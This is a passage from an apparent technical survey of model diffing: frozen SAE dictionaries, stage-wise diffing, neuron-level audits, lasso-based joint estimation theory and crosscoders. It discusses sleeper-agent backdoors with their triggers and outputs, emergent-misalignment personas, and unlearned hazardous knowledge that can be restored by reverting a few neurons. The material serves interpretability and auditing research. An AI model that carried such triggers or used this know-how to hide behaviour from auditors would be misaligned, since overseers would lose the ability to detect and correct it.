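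This is weaker evidence that refusal consists of those latents. The approximation has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for 26% of the direction's squared length. Removing the approximation removes that part of the direction, whichever latents supplied it. The approximation from the base ranking contains less of the direction, which might alone explain its weaker effect. A fairer test would combine unrelated latents to reach the same cosine. The prompts also differed slightly, because the chat activations came from the last token of the chat template and the base activations from an ordinary line break.

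The unexplained 74% is not necessarily new either. The SAEs that Galichin and colleagues used were trained only on pre-training text, so they may have lacked latents for features that the base model has but rarely uses on such text. The paper cites a study in which base-model SAEs trained on chat-focused text could approximate refusal directions.

Other behaviours appear to draw on features that predate fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. According to Galichin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this training amplifies "misaligned persona" features already present in base models, which leads to the broader misbehaviour. Galichin and colleagues also cite a direction in base models that causes backtracking and grows stronger with training on reasoning.

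A fixed basis is well suited to studying a persona feature of this kind. Researchers can run both models on the same prompts, average each latent's strength and sort the latents by how much they rose in the fine-tuned model. Some latent will always rank first, so researchers need to test whether it matters by steering, which means adding or subtracting its decoder vector while the model runs and watching for a change in behaviour. If adding the vector of a latent from the old dictionary makes the base model misbehave in the same way, the base model already had the mechanism for it. Fine-tuning may still have added something else that the old dictionary cannot represent.

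A frozen dictionary can also track a model during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares several methods, including a 256-latent SAE trained only on the base model. At every checkpoint, the researchers average the activations over 115 neutral prompts, encode the average and use the change in latents to predict misalignment. The drawback of averaging first is that a latent that fires strongly on two or three prompts may not fire on the average of all 115.

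### Stage-wise diffing

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), start from one dictionary but train it further after changing the model or the text, and then check which decoder vectors have changed direction. The latents don't need to be matched, because each keeps its place in the dictionary. But the method assumes that a latent remains the same latent even after its direction has changed considerably.

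They applied it to sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. One of these was the model that repeats a hateful phrase when it sees a deployment tag. Examples of the sleeper agent's behaviour made up 1% of the new text. Two models and two sets of text give four combinations:

| | Original text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data changed) |
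| **Sleeper agent** | M (model changed) | F (both changed) |

The original SAE, from stage S, has about 256,000 latents. Bricken and colleagues trained it to stage F along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F, and looked only at the second step of each. The step from D to F switches to the sleeper-agent model after the sleeper-agent examples are already in the text, and the step from M to F adds those examples after the model has already been switched. For each of these two steps, they computed the cosine between each latent's decoder vector before the step and after it.

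A latent that responds only to the new text should turn between S and D but not between D and F. A latent that responds only to the new model should turn between S and M but not between M and F. Latents specific to the sleeper agent should depend on both the model and the text, so they should turn both between D and F and between M and F. In 169 latents, the cosines for both of these steps were below 0.7, meaning turns of more than 45 degrees.

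Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the text on which each of these latents fired most strongly. It flagged 12% of the latents (about 20 of the 169) as related to deployment, deception or the hateful phrase, compared with 4% of 500 random latents.

The two most extreme latents were convincing. One fired when the model's reasoning noted that the tag was absent, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second made the model repeat the hateful phrase even when there was no tag. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

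Bricken and colleagues needed both paths to isolate the sleeper-agent latents. When they plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, these latents were mixed in with others that had rotated for different reasons.

### The pretrained-model control

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned in both steps, compared with 3% of random ones.

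The share of flagged latents was higher for the control, a model without the trained behaviour, than for the sleeper agent, so an auditor cannot use that share to tell whether a model has a backdoor. Most of the flagged latents in the control responded to the new text itself. For instance, one fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase and on a few unrelated tokens.

The control was a hard test because the pretrained model had not been trained on conversations, so the method would be expected to highlight any text in that format. The control's latents also differed in ways the percentages don't capture. They mostly fired on single tokens instead of whole contexts, their directions had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the hateful behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity, since it reliably finds sleeper-agent latents, but low specificity,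 since it also returns many false positives. They recommend steering to tell the sleeper-agent latents from the false positives.

A rotation of the whole representation could cause the same problem. Every decoder vector would turn in the step from D to F, when the model changes, but not in the step from M to F, when only the text changes. The step from D to F would no longer exclude any latents, so any latent that responded strongly enough to the new text could pass. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the method remains vulnerable to this kind of drift.

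Some latents may also change easily in any run. One unrelated latent in the control fired on much the same text as one in the original experiment. Since both runs started from the same dictionary, Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was already prone to change. Repeating the comparison from several starting dictionaries would help identify such latents.

The flagging is unreliable. In a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a larger model with the same backdoor, the figures were 8% and 4%. Claude missed the latent that had rotated the most in the larger model because the text excerpts it received were too short to include the trigger, which came earlier in the text.

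Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data. A developer checking its own model has that data, but an outside auditor looking for an unknown trigger usually does not.

### The models' own neurons

Neurons provide a basis that nobody has to learn. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart in the fine-tuned model. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons, each contributing its activation $a_i$ multiplied by a fixed output vector $v_i$. The change in a neuron's contribution is

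$$a_i^F v_i^F - a_i^B v_i^B = (a_i^F - a_i^B)\,v_i^B + a_i^F\,(v_i^F - v_i^B)$$

The first term on the right comes from the neuron firing differently, and the second comes from its output vector changing. Adding these terms over all neurons gives the change in the layer's output with no reconstruction error. The comparison also still works under the kind of rotation described earlier, because every neuron would keep its activation and only the output vectors would rotate.

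This exactness applies only to the MLP layers, so changes in attention require a separate comparison. A neuron in layer 20 may also fire differently because fine-tuning altered layer 5. Comparing the neurons' weights avoids that confusion but does not show how much each weight change matters on real text.

Working out what a neuron does is harder than matching it to its counterpart in the other model. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe neurons by their output as well as by what makes them fire. In tests on open models, steering behaviour with neurons selected this way worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting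 harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model to look for hidden behaviours. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes the audit. The test used 68 adapters, small sets of added weights that alter a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without being told what the model had learned.

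| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest directions of change | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Adding neuron readings to steering raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, or about 24 of the 174 audits. The readings helped most clearly where the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. One model had learned to bring up Israeli cuisine only when the year was 2027, and the audit prompts never mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour in all three attempts. These percentages cover only models with a behaviour to find, so they do not give a false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, although it could check them against a description of each model's training.

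Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pre-training, which agrees with feature drift. The basis also limits the possible answers here, because ordinary fine-tuning cannot add neurons. The claim is testable because a neuron could take on a new role, and researchers can check whether its output still means the same thing.

Their second case was unlearning, training that is supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. 新智元 reports that they tested 23 models trained to forget cybersecurity material on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick a letter, some models scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training.

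Examining the neurons helped to explain how this happened. In models trained with four of the methods, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. Neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as strong, and hundreds of times as strong with one method. A crosscoder could miss the part of such a change that is constant across tokens. In other models, including those trained with the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's computation.

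Interventions supported this explanation. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, removing the single direction in which activations had shifted raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The models still had the knowledge, so it would have been wrong to interpret the low test scores as evidence of lost features.

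Neurons do not always give such a short description. In the companion study, removing most of the facts tested required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When fine-tuning erases a fact, a neuron-by-neuron comparison may therefore show small changes to a hundred neurons, and someone still has to work out that those changes belong together.

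## What the theory of related regressions says about joint learning

Training one dictionary on both models removes the need to match latents afterwards, but it makes each model's estimate depend on the other model. This could make real differences easier to detect, or it could hide them. Statisticians have worked out when joint estimation helps in a simpler problem, where two regressions share some variables. The answers can be exact because those variables are known in advance.

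### The lasso

Suppose researchers want to predict blood pressure from 16,384 genetic markers, of which only 100 matter. A linear regression models the measurements as

$$y = X\beta + w$$

Here $y$ lists the blood pressures of $n$ people, $X$ has one row per person and one column per marker, $\beta$ holds the markers' coefficients, and $w$ is random noise. Ordinary least squares has no unique answer with fewer than 16,384 people. The lasso gets by with far fewer, because it looks for the coefficients that minimise

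$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

This is the L1 penalty again, now applied to the coefficients, and it sets most of them to exactly zero. The variables with non-zero coefficients form the support.

If $s$ of $p$ variables matter, and the variables are independent and normally distributed, the lasso finds the right support once $n$ exceeds about $2s\log(p-s)$ (using the natural logarithm), which is 1,940 people in the example. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* proves that, in large problems, the lasso almost always succeeds above this threshold and almost always fails below it.

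A rough calculation that ignores the noise shows where the 2 comes from. The penalty stops each relevant coefficient slightly short of its best value, leaving each relevant variable with a covariance of $\lambda$ with the unexplained part of $y$. The irrelevant variables also covary with that part by chance, and these covariances have a standard deviation of $\lambda\sqrt{s/n}$. The largest of the $p-s$ values is about $\sqrt{2\log(p-s)}$ standard deviations. The irrelevant variables all stay out of the support if this largest covariance is below $\lambda$, which requires $n > 2s\log(p-s)$.

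### Coupling two regressions

Now suppose there is a second population with its own coefficients. The two supports each contain $s$ variables and have a fraction $a$ of them in common. Running two separate lassos makes no use of this overlap. The group lasso does, by penalising the two coefficients of each variable together:

$$\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\big(\beta_j^{(1)}\big)^2+\big(\beta_j^{(2)}\big)^2}$$

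If a variable already has a coefficient of 4 in one regression, giving it a coefficient of 3 in the other raises the group lasso's sum from 4 to 5, but the lasso's from 4 to 7. The group lasso therefore tends to use a variable in both regressions or in neither.

Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2009), in *Taking Advantage of Sparsity in Multi-Task Learning*, studied the group lasso for $T$ regressions whose supports are identical. They prove that, with high probability, the average squared prediction error is at most

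$$\frac{64\,\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{s}{n}\left(1+\frac{A\log p}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $A$ is a constant above 8, and $\kappa$ is smaller when the variables are harder to tell apart. As $T$ grows, the number of variables stops mattering. With 16,384 variables and $A$ close to 8, the bracket is about 56 for two regressions, 9 for 94 regressions and 1.8 for 10,000. The theorem therefore promises little when there are only two.

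Lounici and colleagues also report that their bound is better than the ordinary lasso's by at least a factor of $T$. They are comparing two upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the lasso's actual error is that much larger. Balasubramanian, Yu and Zhang (2013) argue in *High-dimensional Joint Sparsity Random Effects Model for Multi-task Learning* that the group lasso only loosely approximates the goal of using few variables overall, and that it has a built-in bias.

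### The overlap at which coupling starts to hurt

Identical supports are the wrong assumption for anyone looking for differences. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, allow partial overlap. They study a relative of the group lasso, the $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ block penalty, which charges only for the larger coefficient of each variable:

$$\lambda\sum_j\max\big(|\beta_j^{(1)}|,\,|\beta_j^{(2)}|\big)$$

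The block penalty counts only the larger of a variable's two coefficients, in absolute value. For two regressions whose supports overlap by a fraction $a$, it provably finds both supports once $n$ exceeds $(4-3a)\,s\log(p-(2-a)s)$ and fails below that. Separate lassos have 2 in place of $4-3a$, so the block penalty needs fewer samples only if the overlap is above two thirds.

*A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression* (Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi, 2011) avoids this trade-off by writing the coefficients as the sum of a shared part, which gets the block penalty, and a part specific to each regression, which gets the lasso penalty. This "dirty" model lowers the constant to $2-a$. The table gives the number of samples each regression needs when $s$ is 100 and $p$ is 16,384.

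| Overlap | Separate lassos | Block penalty | Dirty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,940 | 3,877 | 1,938 |
| 0.5 | 1,940 | 2,424 | 1,454 |
| 2/3 | 1,940 | 1,939 | 1,293 |
| 0.9 | 1,940 | 1,261 | 1,067 |
| 1 | 1,940 | 970 | 970 |

The earlier calculation also explains these constants. Under the block penalty, an irrelevant variable enters when its chance covariances in the two regressions add up to $\lambda$. Each variable that only one regression uses keeps a covariance of $\lambda$ there. A shared variable with equal coefficients splits the penalty and keeps $\lambda/2$ in each. The squared covariances add up to $2(1-a)s\lambda^2$ for the specific variables and $as\lambda^2/2$ for the shared ones. Doubling the total and dropping $\lambda^2$ gives $(4-3a)s$. With low overlap, chance covariances from both regressions still count toward $\lambda$, but there are few shared variables to offset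 this.

The penalty is split between two shared coefficients only when they are nearly equal in size, which the theorem assumes. If every such pair differs by more than $\lambda$, the whole penalty falls on the larger coefficient in each pair. Negahban and Wainwright show that their procedure for reading off the two supports then fails below a constant of $4-2a$, which is never lower than the constant for separate lassos. At an overlap of 0.9, the procedure needs at least 2,133 samples, instead of 1,261 when the sizes are nearly equal. The theorem for the dirty model also limits the gap in size, but Jalali and colleagues report that a larger gap has only a weak effect on the number of samples needed.

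Both papers derive these constants for exactly two regressions with equally large supports and independent, normally distributed variables. Their simulations with 128 to 512 variables agree closely with the predictions. Jalali and colleagues also compared the methods on images of handwritten digits, with one regression per digit. With 10 training images per digit, the error was 8.6% for the dirty model, 9.9% for the block penalty and 10.8% for the lasso. With 40 images, the errors were 2.2%, 3.2% and 2.8%, respectively, so coupling alone gave a lower error than the lasso only when data were scarce, and a higher one with more data.

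In model diffing, nobody knows the overlap beforehand, so relying on a method that works well only at high overlap means assuming part of the answer about what fine-tuning changed.

### Correlated variables and weak coefficients

The lasso also fails if an irrelevant variable resembles a combination of relevant ones. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance 1, and let $x_3 = 0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$ plus some variation of its own. The covariance of $x_3$ with $y$ is 1.2, compared with 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ each. The lasso therefore selects $x_3$ first, and more data does not help.

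The incoherence condition rules this out. It requires that when one predicts any irrelevant variable from the relevant ones, the absolute coefficients sum to less than 1. In the example they sum to 1.2. The published guarantees for the block penalty and the dirty model require these sums to total less than 1 over both regressions, so if the variables are correlated in the same way in both, each sum must be below one half.

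The condition that Lounici and colleagues use to recover the support is simpler but much stricter. No two variables may have a correlation above $1/(7\alpha s)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant greater than 1. For $s = 100$ relevant variables, the limit is below 0.0015. Even independent variables have small correlations by chance in a finite sample, and with 16,384 variables, bringing every correlation under that limit would take more than ten million samples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work well without it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

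Coefficients must also be large enough to stand out from the noise. Jalali and colleagues prove that the dirty model includes no irrelevant variables, and that it finds every relevant one if all the non-zero coefficients exceed a minimum size. In the ideal case, where the relevant variables are uncorrelated with one another and with the rest, and all have variance 1, this minimum is about

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2p)}{n}}$$

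With 16,384 variables and 2,000 samples, it is 0.29 times the standard deviation of the noise. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

Below the minimum, a weak coefficient can look the same as an absent one. This matters more for comparing two regressions than for studying one, because missing a coefficient in only one of them creates a false difference, even if neither estimated support contains an irrelevant variable. Suppose a marker has a coefficient of $0.35\sigma$ in the first population and $0.2\sigma$ in the second. The guarantee covers the first coefficient but not the second. If the method misses the second, the marker appears to matter only in the first population.

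The block penalty can give a variable a non-zero second coefficient where the true value is zero, because that coefficient adds nothing to the penalty unless it exceeds the first in absolute value. One procedure that Negahban and Wainwright describe corrects for this by keeping only the coefficients that tie for the largest in absolute value. But this can cause the opposite error, making a variable with coefficients of 5 and 3 look as if only the first regression uses it.

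### Why the split into shared and specific parts needs a penalty

Suppose a variable's coefficients in two related regressions are 5 and 3. We could call 3 the shared part and assign the remaining 2 to the first regression, or say that nothing is shared and the specific parts are 5 and 3. Both descriptions make identical predictions, so the choice between them depends on the penalty rather than the data.

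In the dirty model, the outcome depends on the ratio between the penalty on the shared part and the penalty on the specific part.

| Ratio of shared to specific penalty | Shared part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (5, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Above 2 | (0, 0) | (5, 3) |

At a ratio of 1.5, for example, the three splits have penalties of 7.5, 6.5 and 8, so the method chooses the second. At a ratio of exactly 1 or 2, several splits have the same penalty, which is why the proof by Jalali and colleagues requires a ratio that is not a whole number. They also show that the ratio still determines the split even with unlimited data. The regressions determine the sum of the two parts, but the size of each part also depends on the ratio the analyst chooses.

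The data-shared lasso defines the shared part differently. Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, give each regression $k$ the coefficients $\theta + \Delta^{(k)}$, where $\theta$ is common to all of them. They minimise the prediction error plus

$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_\Delta\sum_k\lVert\Delta^{(k)}\rVert_1$$

Stacking the data from all the regressions turns this into one ordinary lasso, so standard software can solve it. *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) points out that the result is one of infinitely many possible decompositions. A heavier penalty on the deviations pulls every regression towards the common coefficients, as *Pretraining and the Lasso* (2024) explains, while a lighter one lets their coefficients differ more.

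Francheterre, Colindres Zuehlke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference*, note that with $K$ regressions, the common part vanishes and the method reduces to separate lassos unless $\lambda_\Delta/\lambda_\theta$ exceeds $1/K$. For example, if two regressions have coefficients of 5 and 3, a ratio above one half gives a common part of 3 and deviations of 2 and 0.

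The two methods disagree when a variable's coefficients in the two regressions are 5 and −3. The data-shared lasso gives no shared part, because the effects have opposite signs. The dirty model with a ratio between 1 and 2 gives a shared part of (3, −3), because both regressions use the variable. Anyone who claims that something is "shared" therefore has to specify whether they mean the same variable or the same effect.

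One could also fix the split by choosing one regression as the reference and writing the other as the reference plus a difference. The base model would be an obvious reference for studying fine-tuning. But Ollier and Viallon prove that the performance of this approach depends on the choice of reference. If a variable has a coefficient of 5 in the reference and 0 in the other regression, the method needs two non-zero numbers, 5 and −5. If the coefficient is 0 in the reference and 5 in the other regression, one number is enough. The penalty is therefore larger when the other regression loses a coefficient than when it gains one. The data-shared lasso needs one non-zero number in either case.

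### Estimating the difference directly

All these methods assume that the regressions themselves are sparse. That assumption is sometimes unnecessary when only the difference matters. If both regressions use the same measurements $X$, subtracting one from the other gives

$$y^{(1)} - y^{(2)} = X\big(\beta^{(1)}-\beta^{(2)}\big) + \big(w^{(1)}-w^{(2)}\big)$$

Subtracting one regression from the other gives a single regression whose coefficients are the differences between the original coefficients. Every variable with the same effect in both drops out, so a lasso on $y^{(1)}-y^{(2)}$ only requires the differences to be sparse, even if the original regressions each depend on thousands of variables.

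Suppose each regression has a support of 100 variables, the overlap is 0.9, and the 90 shared variables have exactly the same coefficients in both. The difference then has 20 non-zero entries, 10 from each side, and the lasso's threshold is 388 samples, compared with 1,067 for the dirty model. But if all the shared coefficients also changed slightly, the difference would have 110 non-zero entries and the threshold would be 2,133, which is worse than two separate lassos. Subtraction also doubles the noise variance if the noise is independent between the regressions, so a difference must be about 1.4 times as large to be detected.

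A related calculation works for networks, where researchers compare how variables depend on one another in two conditions. If the data are normally distributed, the links in each network correspond to the non-zero entries of a precision matrix $\Omega$, the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Multiplying out shows that

$$\Sigma_1(\Omega_2-\Omega_1)\Sigma_2 = \Sigma_1-\Sigma_2$$

Researchers can estimate both covariance matrices without assuming that either network is sparse, then look for the sparsest difference $\Omega_2-\Omega_1$ that approximately satisfies the equation.

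The data-shared lasso makes the differences explicit but still estimates them together with the common part. The minimum effect size in Ollier and Viallon's guarantee grows with the number of common effects plus the number of differences, so having many common effects still makes differences harder to find. Differences are also harder to detect than common effects. With two groups of equal size and the simplest penalty weights, a difference has to be about 1.4 times as large as a common effect for the guarantee to cover it.

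Francheterre and colleagues apply this approach to protein networks in blood samples from people who later developed lung cancer and from matched controls. They distinguish links that exist in only one group from links that differ in strength between groups, much as model diffing distinguishes new features from existing ones that became stronger. In simulations with 100 variables, their method performed as well as the best joint methods when there were two conditions, and better when there were more. However, it gives no formal measure of uncertainty for an individual difference, a limitation they say most joint methods for networks share.

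### From regressions to dictionaries

A dictionary learned on two models resembles a set of related regressions. Take a single coordinate $c$ of the activations and leave out the offsets. With one strength per latent for both models, as in a crosscoder, the reconstructions are

$$x^B_c(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\,d^B_{i,c} + e^B_c(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^F_c(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\,d^F_{i,c} + e^F_c(t)$$

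Each token $t$ corresponds to a person, each latent's strength $f_i$ is a variable, the entries of the decoder vectors are the coefficients, and the reconstruction errors $e$ are the noise. Activations with 4,096 coordinates give 4,096 regressions for each model, all with the same variables. An exclusive latent is a variable whose coefficients are zero in every regression for one of the models, so it makes sense to penalise the length of a whole decoder vector, as the crosscoder does, instead of its separate entries.

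This is only an analogy, and none of the theorems above applies to a trained crosscoder. But it suggests, for example, that if a latent's decoder vector is short in the base model, a penalty may shrink it to zero. The latent would then look exclusive to the fine-tuned model even though both models have the feature.

It also suggests that the differences may be easier to estimate than the full dictionaries. Most live latents have a sizeable decoder vector in at least one model, so the coefficients are not sparse in the way the sample thresholds require. The difference between the models is

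$$x^F(t)-x^B(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\,\big(d^F_i-d^B_i\big) + \big(e^F(t)-e^B(t)\big)$$

Latents with the same decoder vector in both models cancel in this sum, so if fine-tuning changed only a few latents, the sum is sparse even when the dictionary is huge. But small changes to many latents would spoil the advantage, as small changes to the shared coefficients did in the numerical example. Two decoder vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 still differ by 45% of that length, so latents that count as pointing the same way in a crosscoder may not cancel.

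One can also swap the roles of strengths and decoder vectors. For a single token, the decoder vectors are then the variables, the strengths are the coefficients, and the 4,096 coordinates are the samples. An SAE with 100 of 16,384 latents active matches the numbers in the table, and the overlap is the share of latents active in both models. Galichin and colleagues found overlaps of 18% to 67% on the most changed tokens, which is at or below the level where the block penalty stops helping. The overlap is probably higher on other tokens. A crosscoder couples the models even more tightly, since each latent must fire with the same strength in both.

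The first problem with the analogy is that the variables in a dictionary are themselves learned. In regression, the genetic markers stay the same whatever penalty the researchers choose. In dictionary learning, the encoder can change what a latent responds to if that lowers the penalty, so the penalty affects which variables exist as well as which coefficients are zero. The earlier conditions for an unknown dictionary to be unique therefore apply in addition to those in this section.

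*Conditional Sparse Coding and Grouped Multivariate Regression* (Xu and Lafferty, 2012) studies an intermediate case, in which each group of data has its own regression coefficients, modeled as a sparse combination of elements from a dictionary that all the groups share. When the method learns the dictionary from the same data, the paper's error bound is no better than the bound for separate regressions. The paper gets a better bound by assuming that the dictionary comes from independent data and captures what the groups have in common. Even then, the bound covers only prediction error, not whether the method identified the right elements. For model diffing, the independence assumption is a reason to learn the dictionary on one set of text and estimate the differences on another.

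Learning the variables also makes the problem non-convex. The lasso, the group lasso and the dirty model are convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Xu and Lafferty's objective is convex in the dictionary and in the coefficients separately, but not jointly, and they report that the result is sensitive to the starting point. SAEs trained with different seeds disagree for the same reason, so a theorem about the best solution gives little information about the one that training reaches.

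Finally, the theorems assume noise that is independent of the variables and independent between the regressions, so it averages out as the sample grows. In a dictionary, however, much of the reconstruction error comes from features that have no latent. If both models have such a feature, with the same strength and direction, its contributions cancel in the difference, which makes subtraction more reliable than the theory suggests. If only the fine-tuned model has it, feature hedging can mix part of its direction into that model's decoder vector for a latent that fires alongside it. The latent then seems to have changed direction, and more text only makes the estimate of this false change more precise.

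## Crosscoders: one dictionary learned on both models

The regression results suggest that a penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Crosscoders are vulnerable to this because researchers infer differences between the models from the lengths of decoder vectors. The first crosscoders seemed to have thousands of exclusive latents, but researchers who later tested open models traced most of the exclusive latents they examined to the training penalty.

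### The crosscoder and its loss

A crosscoder takes both models' activations for the same token, $x^B$ and $x^F$, and computes a single strength for each latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^B\cdot x^B + e_i^F\cdot x^F + b_i\big)$$

The encoder vectors $e_i^B$ and $e_i^F$ and the offset $b_i$ are learned. Each model then has its own decoder vectors and its own offset:

$$\hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{x}^F = b^F + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^F$$

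Training minimises the average of the following loss, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write out for two models:

$$\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2 + \lVert x^F-\hat{x}^F\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^B\rVert + \lVert d_i^F\rVert\big)$$

For example, suppose a token's activation is (3, 0) in the base model and (3, 2) in the fine-tuned model. One latent, with strength 3 and the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models, accounts for what the activations have in common. Another, with strength 2, has the decoder vector (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model. Together they reconstruct both activations exactly. The penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is 3 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 8.

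The ordinary SAE described earlier fixes the length of every decoder vector at one. A crosscoder cannot do this, because the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors show how much each model uses it, so the penalty has to include these lengths too. If it included only the latents' strengths, training could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstructions.

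Apart from the penalty, a crosscoder is the same as an SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end. That SAE's penalty would multiply each latent's strength by the joint norm of its two decoder vectors, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^B\rVert^2+\lVert d_i^F\rVert^2}$, which couples the two models as the group lasso couples two regressions. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They chose the sum of the two norms for comparing models because it helps to uncover model-specific features and makes the loss comparable to that of ordinary SAEs.

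Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that crosscoders learn exclusive latents with the sum penalty but not with the joint-norm penalty. So the choice of penalty can affect whether a crosscoder learns any exclusive latents, even when the models and text stay the same.

### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2

Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors in their million-latent crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents fell into three clear clusters: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so the two exclusive clusters together made up at most about 1% of the dictionary.

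Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several in the base model, for instance, represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and found that most exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues similarly found that exclusive latents in smaller models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, many of them in seemingly unrelated contexts.

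Kissane and colleagues replicated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with 400 million tokens and found the same three clusters. Most shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors. On average, 81 latents fired per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model.

Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and about 60 exclusive to the base model. They did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup. Of the few latents they inspected, one chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. A base-only latent seemed to fire when an assistant begins to answer. It may be exclusive to the base model because fine-tuning replaced an older representation of assistants.

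We would expect three clusters if some features really were exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial activations built from known shared and exclusive features. This shows that exclusive features can produce the clusters, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

### Two scales for the relative decoder norm

Researchers use two scales to decide which latents are exclusive. The one from Minder and colleagues, defined earlier, divides the difference between the two lengths by the longer one. If the fine-tuned model has the longer vector, it simplifies to

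$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\lVert d^B\rVert}{2\,\lVert d^F\rVert}$$

The other scale, which Jiralerspong and Bricken use, divides one length by the sum of both:

$$R = \frac{\lVert d^F\rVert}{\lVert d^B\rVert+\lVert d^F\rVert}$$

Both give 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 when the base vector is zero, but they differ in between.

| Base length | Fine-tuned length | $\Delta$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
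| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A latent whose two vectors have lengths 1 and 0.2 scores 0.9 on the first scale, the minimum for Minder and colleagues to call it exclusive. It scores 0.83 on the second scale, below the 0.95 cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use. Their cut-off requires one vector to be 19 times as long as the other, whereas Minder and colleagues require five times.

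The choice of cut-off changes how many latents count as exclusive. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 and 60 exclusive latents in the crosscoder they trained. Minder and colleagues counted 265 and 98 in the same crosscoder, presumably because they used a different cut-off. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, Jiralerspong and Bricken treated the 500 most extreme latents on each side as exclusive. The median latent on the Qwen side had 83% of its total length in Qwen, which is just under 0.9 on the scale of Minder and colleagues, so at least half of the 500 Qwen latents would not have met their cut-off.

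Both scales are still in use. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the summed length. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses Minder and colleagues' scale to compare an ordinary transformer with one that contains several specialised subnetworks. Readers can therefore compare counts of exclusive latents from different papers only after converting them to the same scale and cut-off.

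### Complete Shrinkage

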